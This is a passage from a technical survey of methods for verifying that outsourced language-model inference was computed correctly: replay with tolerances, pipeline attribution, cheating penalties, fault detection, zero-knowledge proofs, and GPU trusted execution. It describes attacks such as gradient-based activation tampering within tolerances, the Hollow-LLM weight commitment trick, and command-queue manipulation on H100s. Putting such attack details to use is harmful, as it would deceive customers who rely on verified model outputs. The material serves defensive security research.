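Any tolerance leaves room for a worker to introduce deliberate errors, so the researchers attacked their own thresholds. The attacker knew the model, the input and every threshold. It used gradient descent to add small changes to the activations throughout the model, keeping each change within the tolerance and trying to make the model pick a specific wrong answer. The targets were a wrong category for BERT-large (a text classifier) and ResNet-152 (an image classifier), and a wrong next token for Qwen3-8B. The researchers divided the targets into five groups by how far they scored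 below the correct answer. The table shows the success rate for the group where the attack worked most often.

| Tolerance | BERT-large | Qwen3-8B | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case theoretical bound | 58.6% | 12.6% | 0% |
| Probabilistic theoretical bound | 0% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Measured thresholds | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The result in the last row held with thresholds at one, two and three times the measured errors, and 1,000 honest runs raised no false alarms. The theoretical bounds alone would therefore leave a gap for language models, so the procedure ends with a committee.

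The 0% for Qwen3-8B doesn't cover tokens with nearly tied scores. The researchers picked each target at random from its group, and the reported figures imply that even the closest group scored roughly 18 points below the top token. The attack closed that gap by about 0.8 points on average within the measured thresholds, and by about 2 points with the thresholds tripled. That is far too little to reach those targets, but it would be enough to swap two nearly tied tokens. *TAO* proposes settling near-ties with a rule fixed in advance, such as one based on a public hash, so that the worker can't choose the winner.

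When nobody objects, the protocol adds little overhead. The software settings it requires slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3%. However, the tests used 32-bit arithmetic, and services commonly run 16-bit formats, which need half the memory. Each new type of GPU or software version also needs fresh measurements, because honest workers may otherwise exceed the old thresholds. The protocol can catch a wrong result only if somebody with the weights and enough GPUs reruns the request during the objection period.

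### Attribution: which worker caused the error

In a pipeline, an error can become visible far from where it started. Attribution means identifying which worker introduced it.

Suppose a pipeline of three workers passes along a single number. Worker 1 doubles it, worker 2 adds 3, and worker 3 multiplies by 10. For an input of 5, the correct outputs are 10, 13 and 130. Worker 1 dishonestly sends 12 instead of 10. Workers 2 and 3 compute their steps correctly and send 15 and 150.

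A verifier could replay the whole pipeline from the original input, or replay each worker's step on the number that worker actually received.

| Worker | Output sent | Replay from the original input | Difference | Replay from the received input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 15 | 13 | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| 3 | 150 | 130 | 20 | 150 | 0 |

Rounding errors can build up along a pipeline, so a replay from the original input may have to tolerate a larger difference, say 5. The verifier then clears workers 1 and 2 and blames worker 3, who did nothing wrong. If the verifier instead recomputes each step from the input that worker received, it only has to allow for the rounding of one step. With a tolerance of 1, worker 1 fails, and workers 2 and 3 pass.

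To check each worker this way, the verifier needs a trustworthy record of the numbers exchanged, such as signed commitments at each hand-off.

### VeriLLM: checking each worker on its own input

Wang and colleagues built VeriLLM around such a record. The system runs models on strangers' machines, and several machines hold a copy of each group of layers. A scheduler assigns one of them to do the work and others to verify it, using a verifiable random function, which produces random numbers and a proof that nobody picked them.

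For every token, the working machine builds a Merkle tree over its output activations and signs the root. The scheduler checks the signature, adds its own, stores the activations and passes them to the next group. If the activations change on the way, the signatures show who changed them.

Once the answer is complete, each verifier recomputes its group of layers' output from the recorded input in one prefill pass. No verifier has to wait for another group, so the verifiers can check all the layers at the same time. Those for the last group also check that the recomputed scores lead to the reported token, which works when the model always picks the highest-scoring token.

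Verifiers have a reason to be lazy. Most work is honest, so a verifier who computes nothing and always reports a match will usually be right. Researchers call this the verifier's dilemma. VeriLLM deals with it by fixing the order of events:

1. Each verifier commits to its own recomputed activations.
2. The scheduler sends the verifiers the working machine's output. They compare it with their own results and commit to a verdict without revealing it.
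3. Only then does the random function choose which entries each verifier must open.
4. A verifier whose entries don't match those of the working machine within the tolerance loses its deposit.

A verifier who skipped the computation had no correct result to commit to in the first step. In a test of the sampling, opening 1% of the entries missed fewer than one in 10,000 bad cases, and opening 0.2% missed 1.6% of them.

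Hardware differences were easy to distinguish from the use of a quantized model. When an Apple M4 and an NVIDIA RTX 5090 ran the same 7-billion-parameter model, 1,240 of 3,584 activation entries matched exactly, compared with only 29 when the worker ran a quantized copy. In tests with deliberate cheating, the system caught over 99.8% of cases of quantization, early stopping, forged output and lazy verification, and penalized the cheater within three seconds.

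Wang and colleagues put the overhead of verification at 0.78% of inference time, but their own timings suggest it is higher. For a 512-token prompt and a 128-token answer, inference took 1,278 milliseconds, the verifiers' computation 33, recording the results on a blockchain 15, and relaying and signing the activations 46. The verifiers' computation and the blockchain recording together make up 3.5% of the total. The verifiers work in parallel, so these elapsed times understate the extra compute.

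VeriLLM assumes that most verifiers in the pool are honest, although a small committee may have a dishonest majority. A worker whose result the committee rejects can appeal to a larger one. If the larger committee sides with the worker, the verifiers who voted to reject lose their deposits. Appeals protect honest workers from a dishonest committee, but a dishonest worker has no reason to appeal when such a committee approves a false result. In that case, VeriLLM relies on an honest verifier to submit a cryptographic proof of the error. Computing this proof takes far longer than computing the answer.

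### TOPLOC v2 and stage-by-stage replay

Prime Intellect, a company that develops decentralized AI infrastructure, has run a pipeline of this kind on a large scale. Its SYNTHETIC-2 project generated a training dataset with models too large for one machine. Over 1,250 GPUs, from consumer RTX 4090s to data-centre H200s, joined in three days. Each device held one stage of the model and streamed its activations to the next. Anyone could take part without permission, and Prime Intellect checked the workers with TOPLOC v2, which extends the fingerprinting scheme to pipelines.

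The original TOPLOC fingerprints the activation that leaves the last layer. In a pipeline, that activation depends on every worker's computation, so a mismatch shows that something went wrong but not where. To find the faulty stage, a verifier needs a fingerprint from each one. It can then replay the model one stage at a time, starting from the prompt, and stop at the first stage whose fingerprint doesn't match.

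Fingerprints take far less storage than the full record that VeriLLM keeps, but a verifier can't restart the model from a fingerprint. It has to either feed each stage its own replayed activations or obtain the worker's in full. If it uses its own, a small error at an early worker can stay within the tolerance there and first exceed it at a later, honest worker, as in the three-worker example.

### Making cheating unprofitable

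Once a verifier can name the worker responsible, it can fine that worker. Cheating loses money on average when qP > (1 − q)g, where q is the chance of being caught, P the penalty and g the money saved by cheating. Suppose an honest answer costs 1 cent of compute and a smaller model's answer costs 0.2 cents, so g is 0.8 cents. If the verifier catches 5% of wrong answers, the penalty has to exceed 0.95 × 0.8 / 0.05, or about 15 cents. If it catches one in 1,000, the penalty has to exceed about eight dollars.

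False accusations raise the required penalty, because honest workers sometimes pay it too. *TAO* accounts for this with the condition P > g / (q − f), where f is the chance that an honest answer draws a penalty. The condition also assumes that a cheater keeps the savings even when caught. In the example with q at 5%, a false accusation rate of 1% raises the required penalty to 20 cents. The required penalty grows without limit as f approaches q.

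Deposits can keep out people who own a GPU but have little money. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) proposes using the worker's unpaid earnings instead. The service holds back each payment for a week, and a worker caught cheating loses everything still pending. A worker who completes 2,000 jobs a day has 14,000 payments at stake. If audits catch 90% of the cheated jobs they check, auditing about eight jobs in 100,000 is enough to make cheating unprofitable. A busier worker has more at stake and needs a lower audit rate, so every worker needs the same number of audits, about one every three days with a safety factor of two. New workers have little to lose, so the service audits their first jobs almost every time.

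Lin and Zhang also show that a poor test can make the scheme impossible. More frequent audits catch more cheaters but punish more honest workers in the same proportion. If honest workers will accept losing at most 1% of their income to false accusations, and the test catches 90% of cheating, it must wrongly flag no more than 0.9% of honest jobs. A threshold at the 99th percentile of honest runs, which flags 1%, would slightly exceed that limit. A second check or an appeal could lower the rate.

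Penalties still don't deter an intruder, or anyone who values a wrong answer more than the money at stake. Lin and Zhang cap the gain from cheating at the price of one job and set their audit rate so that the expected loss matches that gain. At eight audits per 100,000 jobs, one falsified answer has about a 0.007% chance of being caught. *TAO* considers a worker who deliberately tampers with activations, but it counts only the job's fee as income, not anything an outsider might pay for the wrong answer.

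### Finding faulty machines in training

Penalties can't deter a broken chip. The most developed methods for finding a faulty chip among thousands come from training, in which many machines repeatedly adjust a model's weights together. The machines combine their results after each step, so a wrong number from one soon reaches all of them and can no longer be traced to its source. The hardest cases involve silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error.

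*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese technology company finds faulty machines. Its engineers once needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find them. When simpler remedies fail, the company's system, ByteRobust, now uses dual-phase replay, which reruns a shortened version of the training job on small groups of machines, then regroups the machines and reruns it.

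The first phase splits 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, into six groups of four consecutive machines. If machine 13 is faulty, the error reappears in the group of machines 12 to 15. The second phase forms six new groups by taking every sixth machine, and the error reappears in the group of machines 1, 7, 13 and 19. Only machine 13 is in both groups, so the system removes it.

Each group splits the model across its machines the same way the original job did, because some faults appear only under that pattern of work. The method assumes a single faulty machine, which Wan and colleagues say is the usual case. If two machines were faulty and fell in different groups both times, the overlaps would point to four suspects. Across 19 training jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs each, ByteRobust needed dual-phase replay for only 1.23% of failures. Monitoring and removing obviously faulty machines resolved 32.52%,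 and restarting alone resolved 22.70%.

ByteRobust replays work after stopping the job. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that uses voting to look for faults while training continues. Large training jobs already contain the duplicates that voting requires, because many groups of machines hold the same part of the model and train it on different data. Llama 3 405B was trained with 128 copies of each part.

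At regular intervals, SCOUT takes the input to one layer from one machine and sends it, with the state of the random number generator, to every machine that holds a copy of that layer. Each machine recomputes the layer with deterministic kernels and reduces the result to a 64-bit signature. If more than half the signatures agree, SCOUT reports the machines that differ. If there is no majority, or only two machines to compare, it reports a disagreement without identifying the faulty machine. Wang estimates that testing one layer of a 50-layer model with three inputs every 20 training steps would add about 0.3% to the training time.

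On 16 A100 GPUs, SCOUT identified the faulty machine in all 344 tests with deliberately corrupted numbers, including 64 in which the change was nearly invisible. It raised no alarm in 30 clean runs. Software injected the faults, so the tests don't show how many real hardware faults the system would catch. It would miss faults that don't recur during a replay and faults that affect most of the copies in the same way.

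A provider that serves one model from many identical pipelines also has duplicate workers, and could compare them in the same way to find faulty hardware. The method isn't designed to catch a dishonest operator, who could compute the replayed layer correctly and falsify the ordinary work between replays.

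## Mathematical proofs that the computation was done correctly

Replay, voting and spot checks all require somebody to repeat part of the work. But some computations, including the matrix multiplications that make up most of a layer, take far less work to check than to carry out. A verifier can use this to check an entire forward pass with much less arithmetic than the pass takes. In the most developed systems, the verifier needs neither a GPU nor a copy of the weights.

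### Checking a matrix product with a random vector

Suppose a verifier gives a worker two matrices, A and B, and the worker returns a matrix C that should equal AB. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to test C without multiplying A by B. The verifier picks a random vector r, computes Br and then A(Br), and compares the result with Cr. If C = AB, the two always match, because A(Br) = (AB)r.

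For example, let A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]. Then AB = [[19, 22], [43, 50]], but a dishonest worker returns 51 instead of 50 as the last entry. The table shows the check with two choices of r.

| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | error caught |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | error missed |

The vector (1, 0) misses the error because its zero cancels the second column of C, which contains the wrong entry. If the verifier picks each entry of r as 0 or 1 by tossing a coin, it misses this error half the time.

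A verifier can check a claimed matrix product C = AB by drawing a random vector r and testing whether Cr = A(Br). If C is wrong, the error matrix D = C − AB has at least one nonzero entry d, and C passes only if every entry of Dr is zero. For any choice of the other entries of r, at most one value of the entry that multiplies d makes the total for d's row zero. A verifier who draws each entry of r uniformly from p possible values therefore accepts a wrong C with probability at most 1/p. With two billion possible values, one check is enough for almost any purpose.

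In the five-worker example, the activations for the 1,000-token prompt form a matrix with 1,000 rows and 8,192 columns. Multiplying it by a square weight matrix takes about 67 billion multiplications, while Freivalds' check takes about 84 million, roughly 800 times fewer.

The verifier has to pick r after it receives C, because a worker who knew that r was (1, 0) could change the second column of C without being caught. The arithmetic also has to be exact. In floating point, A(Br) and Cr round differently even when the worker is honest, so the check would need a tolerance.

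Two early systems applied such checks to neural networks. Slalom, by Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh, ran the nonlinear steps inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of a processor. It sent the matrix products to a faster, untrusted GPU and tested the results with Freivalds' check. SafetyNets needed no trusted hardware but restricted the kinds of network it could verify. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as verifying matrix multiplications together with polynomial activation layers.

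Freivalds' check alone doesn't help a hospital workstation much, because the verifier needs the weights and the activations on both sides of every matrix product, and the check doesn't cover a transformer's exponentials, divisions and square roots. Full proof systems deal with both problems.

### Turning the model into integers

Proof systems avoid rounding errors by working in a finite field, which consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with totals wrapping round to 0 when they reach p. Almost every step of a proof relies on the fact that, in a large field, two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so comparing them at one random point nearly always reveals that they differ.

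The model first has to become an integer program, similar to those in Karim's exact integer inference. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, did this for several Qwen models. Activations are 24-bit integers, which the program rounds to 8 bits, the size of the weights, before each matrix multiplication. Each row of activations and each column of weights has its own power-of-two scale. Because these scales are constant within each sum of products, the program can compute the sum exactly in integers and apply the scales once at the end.

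The worker also proves that it rounded correctly. To round 1,234 / 256 to the nearest integer, the program adds 128 to 1,234, divides by 256, and keeps the whole part of the quotient, which is 5. The worker supplies the 5 and the remainder, 82, and proves that 1,234 + 128 = 5 × 256 + 82 and that the remainder is between 0 and 255. Without the limit on the remainder, the worker could claim that the result is 4, with a remainder of 338.

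Arithmetic in a finite field wraps around at a prime p, which gives a dishonest worker another way to cheat. If p = 7, then 3 + 5 equals 1, so a worker could present 1 where the true total is 8. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, which lets a GPU handle each number quickly, but a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit integers can reach about half a billion. Solberg therefore proves, for every operation, limits that keep both sides of each equation below p. Earlier systems such as zkLLM and zkGPT use primes of more than 250 bits, far larger than any intermediate value, but each multiplication then takes more computation.

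### The sumcheck protocol, step by step

The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check a long sum without adding it up. The wrong matrix product above is small enough to show how it works.

Each matrix can first be written as a formula. With rows and columns numbered 0 and 1, the entry of A in row x and column k is a(x, k) = 1 + 2x + k; for instance, a(1, 1) = 4. Likewise, the entries of B are b(k, y) = 5 + 2k + y. The worker's false C has the formula 19 + 24x + 3y + 5xy, while the true product has 4xy as its last term. The formulas also have values at points outside the matrix, and the verifier tests them there.

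1. The verifier picks a random point, say x = 2 and y = 3. The worker's formula gives 106, although the true product gives 100.
2. By the rule for multiplying matrices, this value should equal a(2, 0) · b(0, 3) + a(2, 1) · b(1, 3), so the worker has to defend the claim that this sum is 106.
3. The verifier asks for a(2, k) · b(k, 3) as a polynomial in k. The honest reply is (5 + k)(8 + 2k) = 40 + 18k + 2k², whose values at 0 and 1 are 40 and 60. They add up to 100, which would expose the worker, so it sends 43 + 18k + 2k² instead. The values are now 43 and 63, which add up to 106.
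4. The verifier picks another random number, say k = 4. The worker's polynomial gives 147, but a(2, 4) · b(4, 3) = 9 × 16 = 144, so the verifier rejects C.

Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points. If the verifier picks k at random from two billion values, a false polynomial from the worker has about a one in a billion chance of passing the check.

When a model's activations have 4,096 entries, each sum has 4,096 terms. Indexing them takes 12 bits, so k becomes 12 variables and the protocol runs for 12 rounds, one per variable. In each round the worker sends a quadratic, specified by three numbers, so the verifier handles 36 numbers instead of the 4,096-term sum.

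At the end of the sumcheck, the verifier needs one value of a and one of b. In a transformer, B usually holds weights, so the worker can open the value of b from a polynomial commitment to the model. A holds activations from an earlier step, so the value of a becomes a claim about that step, which the worker proves with another sumcheck. Liang and colleagues describe how the GKR (Goldwasser-Kalai-Rothblum) protocol works back in this way from the output to the input, which the verifier already knows. The verifier never has to see the activations in between.

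The worker can also run the protocol alone, getting each random number by hashing everything it has sent so far. This method was unsafe for the protocol that opens random paths because the worker could retry until a favourable number came up, but retrying is much less useful here. Solberg puts the chance of error at 2⁻¹⁰³ per attempt, so a worker that made 2⁶⁰ attempts would have about a one in nine trillion chance of success.

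### Lookup tables for everything else

Exponentials and square roots aren't low-degree polynomials, so proof systems replace them with tables. The worker looks up each result in a public table of inputs and outputs, then proves that every pair it used appears in the table.

LogUp, a widely used method, turns this into a comparison of two sums of fractions. Suppose a table allows the values 1, 4 and 9, and the worker used 4 twice and 9 once. It reports the counts 0, 2 and 1. For every number Z at which the fractions have a value,

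1/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 9) = 0/(Z − 1) + 2/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 9)

If the worker had used 5, which isn't in the table, the left side would contain the term 1/(Z − 5), which no choice of counts could produce on the right. The verifier compares the two sides at one random Z, using sumcheck to handle the long sums.

This method has its own wrapping problem. In a finite field p equals 0, so a worker who used the forbidden 5 exactly p times would add p/(Z − 5) = 0 to the left side and pass. Large models do enough lookups to make this possible. Running 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B takes about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times Sable's prime. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into groups of about a billion and counts each group separately.

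The number of entries in a table limits its accuracy. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses tables with 65,536 entries. In tests on three models of up to 1.1 billion parameters, replacing the exact functions with these tables changed perplexity by less than 0.0001.

### Binding every activation in between

Even if each layer is proven correct, a worker could output one set of numbers from layer 12 and feed a different set into layer 13. NanoZK prevents this with a commitment to the activations at each boundary. The proof for layer 12 shows that its output matches the commitment, and the proof for layer 13 shows that its input matches the same one. To use different numbers, a worker would have to open one commitment to two different sets of values. The chance of a false proof for the whole model is at most the sum of the chances at the individual steps. Wang calculates this sum to be around 10⁻³⁷.

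Separate proofs also let several machines prove different layers at the same time. In the five-worker pipeline, each worker could in principle prove its own 16 layers, and a worker that sent false activations could not produce a valid proof. The verifier could then identify the faulty worker without a dispute or a vote.

These proofs also catch the narrow changes that random sampling misses. Altering one entry out of 4,096 makes one of the equations false, and the verifier detects this almost as reliably as it detects a substituted model.

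A proof covers only the steps its equations include. Liang and colleagues' protocol, published in July 2026 as GKR-HND, applies GKR to a type of transformer designed to separate its polynomial part from its nonlinear corrections, such as the scaling factors for normalization. The proof covers the polynomial part and takes the corrections as given. With 1,000 tokens and 32 attention heads, that leaves 66,000 unproved numbers per layer. A worker who falsified them would change the activations and could still prove the rest. Liang and colleagues suggest that a second, independent worker could recompute the corrections, but their experiments don't include that step.

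### Correct proofs and secret weights

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was done correctly and reveals nothing else about its private inputs, which here are usually the weights and activations. A proof can be sound without being zero-knowledge.

Each Sable proof opens part of every column of weights at 153 random places. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would give a customer enough information to reconstruct all the weights. This doesn't matter for open-weight models, but a company that used Sable for a closed model would eventually reveal its weights.

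Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which keeps a model's weights secret by hiding them behind random numbers that a limited number of proofs use up. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that committing to a model takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests.

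Zero knowledge protects the provider's secrets but doesn't hide the customer's data from the provider. In NanoZK, for example, the provider still reads the prompt, so a customer who wants to hide it also needs private inference.

### What the proofs cost

ZKML, a 2024 compiler by Chen, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and Kang, automatically generates proofs for many kinds of model. Later systems use proofs designed for transformers. One of them, *zkGPT* by Qu, Sun and colleagues, cut the time to prove a GPT-2 inference from more than an hour to about 22 seconds. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and its smallest version has 124 million parameters. The times in the table are not directly comparable because they come from different hardware and cover different amounts of work.

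| System | Model | Hardware | What the time covers | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | GPT-2 | 32 CPU threads | one inference | 67 min | 7.8 KB |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 32 CPU threads | one token | 21.8 s | 101 KB |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | one GPU | one inference | 388 s | 183 KB |
| NanoZK | test model, 128 numbers per activation | one CPU | one layer | 94 s | 5.7 KB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters) | one H100 | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | about 220 s | 19 MB per request |
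| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | one RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 tokens, with every generated token | 92.5 s | 141 MB |

Checking a proof is much quicker than producing one. Anchuri and colleagues, the source of the zkLLM figures in the table, report a verification time of 2.36 seconds. Accounts differ on how much of the inference zkLLM covers. Solberg says it covers whole models of up to 13 billion parameters, but Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, say it concentrates on particular components such as softmax.

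NanoZK's figures for larger models are projections. Wang estimates that proving one layer the size of GPT-2's would take 68 seconds on a GPU, or about 14 minutes for all 12 layers in sequence. Checking the proofs would take about six minutes on one thread, which is slow for a model that a laptop can run in a fraction of a second.

DeepProve, a system by Gailly and colleagues, proves all the tokens of an answer. It handles about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and about 86 for Gemma 3, a small Google model. Spreading the work over several machines raises the rate to up to 1,855 tokens per minute, and verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Proving speed depends heavily on the number of tokens. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) used DeepProve's prover on 32 CPU threads and needed 104 seconds for 16 tokens of GPT-2 Small. Proving 32 tokens took only about 1.8 times as long as proving 4, so the proving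 time per token fell by more than three quarters.

FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100 for a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters. The model uses only about 17 billion of them for any one token, and the prover skips the rest. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference on eight H100s across the tests, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

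### Proving a complete answer

The best current proving time for a complete answer is Sable's 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens of prompt and answer combined. That is 41 to 50 times as long as the same GPU takes to run the integer model on those tokens, and it costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. The verifier downloads 141 megabytes and checks them in 19 seconds on one processor core. Proving four such sequences together takes 253 seconds, and proving one sequence of 16,384 tokens takes 398 seconds.

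FlashProve processes more tokens per second on a bigger model, but its default proof covers less. According to Solberg, it checks only that one token was the model's top choice given the 1,024 tokens before it. An optional mode checks every token of a reply, but with a looser test than whether each was the top choice. Neither mode checks random sampling, and a reply that the provider cut short passes as complete.

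The statement in Sable's proof has five parts: the commitment to the weights, the rules for choosing tokens and stopping, the prompt, the answer, and a random value from the customer. The proof shows that the committed model, following those rules, produces that answer from that prompt. This rules out several kinds of cheating that fingerprints allow.

- A provider can't cut an answer short to save money, because the proof also covers the rule for stopping.
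- It can't choose a convenient random seed, because the program derives the seed from the customer's random value, the prompt and the weights. It could refuse to answer until it likes the seed, so Solberg suggests that customers count refusals.
- It can't add a hidden system prompt. The customer has to receive the full token sequence, and a proof for a different sequence fails.

The steering attack, in which a provider obtains valid fingerprints for an altered answer, fails too, because a Sable proof also has to show that the unaltered model would have chosen every word of that answer, and it would not have.

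A mathematical proof can give a hospital that relies on a single diagnosis close to the certainty that random audits can't provide, if the doctor can wait a minute and a half for the proof. Proving every request would be far too expensive for a busy chat service. Proving a random 1% of requests, at 41 to 50 times the cost of inference, would add 41% to 50% to the service's computing bill.

All of these guarantees assume that the verifier's program matches the mathematics. FlashProve's team proved the protocol's soundness in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and wrote a second verifier in it. The faster everyday verifier agreed with the Lean version on every test proof. Pogorelec notes, however, that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system.

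### The integer model and the served model

These systems prove statements about an integer model, while most services run a floating-point one. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, points out that the two diverge on long sequences and when two tokens have nearly equal scores, and that an honest provider then cannot give a valid proof.

On a standard set of Wikipedia text, Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same top token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher. FlashProve's integer model differed from the 16-bit one at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If positions were independent, a 200-token answer would match in full less than one time in a million, even at the 6.8% rate. Models' outputs usually match more often on text the models wrote themselves, but every token would still have to match.

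The provider can avoid the mismatch by serving the integer model, as Solberg intends. Customers then get slightly different answers than the original model would give, though the loss in accuracy is small on some tasks. Integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the 16-bit versions on MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Some inputs push an intermediate value out of range. The integer model has no defined output for these inputs, so an honest prover has to stop.

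Song, an independent researcher, tries to prove the floating-point computation directly. The serving program runs unmodified and records its activations. A prover then picks blocks of the computation at random, recomputes each one from its recorded inputs inside a proof, and shows that the recorded output is within the rounding error allowed for that operation. On Qwen3-0.6B, a proof took 450 seconds and was 8 megabytes. Song has not yet shown that the fast version of the prover is zero-knowledge.

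The default settings let a provider skip just under half the computation, or replace just under half the generated tokens, and always pass. Song chose them to catch wholesale cheating, such as routing a request to a cheaper model. Lowering that limit from half to 10% takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much work to prove. Song's guarantee explicitly excludes small changes to the output, so this method doesn't protect a patient whose answer has one wrong word.

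*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also saves work by proving only a random selection of layers, for models up to Llama-2-70B. Unlike Song's method, it still proves an integer version of the model. Its result for the largest model comes from a single run.

### Whose weights are they?

A proof shows that an answer was computed from the committed weights, but not which model those weights belong to. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute the commitment from the published file and confirm that it matches the advertised model. Solberg proposes a public registry for these commitments and warns that the server must never supply them, because a provider could give customers the commitment to a cheaper model and then produce valid proofs for every answer from that model.

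When a model's weights are private, customers can't rerun its computation. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, July 2026) shows that a provider can commit to weights that fit the large architecture it advertises but need only a much smaller model's computation, and still give valid proofs for every answer.

Gong and colleagues say the provider's equations do hold, so the mathematics isn't at fault. They call for further protections that tie a valid proof to the amount of computation. They suggest that, until those exist, tests of the model's behaviour, comparisons with a reference model, or usage data from the machines might expose the more extreme cases. They exclude from the attack services whose weights are public or tied to a reference model.

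An outside evaluator can provide such a reference for a closed model. The provider publishes its commitment, and the evaluator tests the model and asks for proofs that the answers came from the committed weights. Customers later check their own proofs against the same commitment to confirm that they are being served the model the evaluator tested, whatever its size. Constantin lists this among the uses Anthropic sees for FlashProve.

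The provider also has to commit to the weights before anyone tampers with them. An intruder who alters the weights in a server's memory after the provider publishes the commitment can't produce a valid proof for the altered model. But if the intruder alters the weight file before the provider commits to it, the proofs will be valid even though the model has been altered. Only the evaluator's tests or a comparison with a trusted copy would then reveal the change.

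## Hardware isolation and attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose memory the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. It aims to prevent anyone from changing the activations, whereas commitments, replay and proofs let a worker compute whatever it likes and rely on the verifier to look for errors afterwards. A TEE usually reduces a server's speed by 1% to 20%, while mathematical proofs take too much computation to use for every request on a busy service.

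Attestation doesn't require anyone to compare the activations with a reference, so rounding differences don't matter, and the customer needs neither the weights nor a GPU. But the customer has to trust the chipmaker and the program that runs inside the trusted execution environment (TEE).

### Confidential virtual machines

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs on a physical host. A program on the host, the hypervisor, manages the virtual machines and can normally read and write all their memory, so an intruder with administrator access to the host can too. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor blocks this access. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

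Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes a service that lets WhatsApp users ask a language model to summarize their messages, designed so that Meta itself can't read them. The service runs in a virtual machine on an AMD processor, which encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host never sees. Encryption alone would not stop the hypervisor from overwriting a page of memory or restoring an old copy, so the processor also keeps a table of each page's owner and checks it before allowing access.

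NVIDIA extended this protection to GPUs with the H100, and its newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, also have it. The company publishes few details of the design, but Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out much of it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting the traffic between NVIDIA's drivers and an H100 and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents.

### An activation's path through the server

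Suppose worker 3 in the five-worker pipeline is a server with eight H100s, which runs layers 33 to 48 inside a confidential virtual machine.

1. The activations from worker 2 arrive over an encrypted network connection that ends inside the virtual machine. They go into its private memory, which the processor encrypts and protects against changes by the host.
2. The GPUs can't read that private memory. The driver therefore encrypts the activations again and puts them in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the host can read and write. Each message carries a tag, so a GPU rejects any message that somebody has altered.
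3. A copy engine in the GPU fetches the message, checks the tag and decrypts the activations into a protected region of the GPU's memory. On an H100 they are not encrypted there. A firewall in the GPU blocks the host from reading or writing the region, so the protection is access control only.
4. The GPUs exchange partial results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. On H100s this traffic is neither encrypted nor integrity-protected.
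5. The finished activations return through the bounce buffer under a different key. The virtual machine checks them and sends them to worker 4 over another encrypted connection.

The bounce buffer also has to withstand an attacker who resends a genuine message. In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain that the sender and receiver each count messages and use the count in the encryption. If an attacker on the host records message 41 and sends it again in place of message 42, the GPU tries to decrypt it as message 42, and the tag check fails.

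Only an attacker with physical access can exploit the two unencrypted stages. Meta, whose service runs on H100s, argues that the GPU's packaging makes its memory hard to tap, and that NVLink is hard to intercept because it is very fast and nobody sells equipment for doing so. Both arguments hold only if the attacker lacks the right tools.

NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted on H100 servers to improve performance. Blackwell chips encrypt it, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a later system, Vera Rubin NVL72, that extends the protected area to 72 GPUs in one rack. It is less clear whether all Blackwell chips encrypt their own memory. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues say in *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) that the B100 does, but NVIDIA's release notes mention encrypted memory traffic specifically for the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell board with external memory.

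### Gaps in the GPU's protection

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading all 4.2 million fields of an H100's control registers from the host. In confidential mode, 99.78% of them returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values, and no public document explains what those fields do.

They also found that the driver encrypts the contents of its management commands to the GPU but leaves the queue information around them exposed. An attacker on the host could change the pointers that mark the next command to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder genuine commands. The driver also relies on unprotected signals to determine when the GPU has finished erasing memory.

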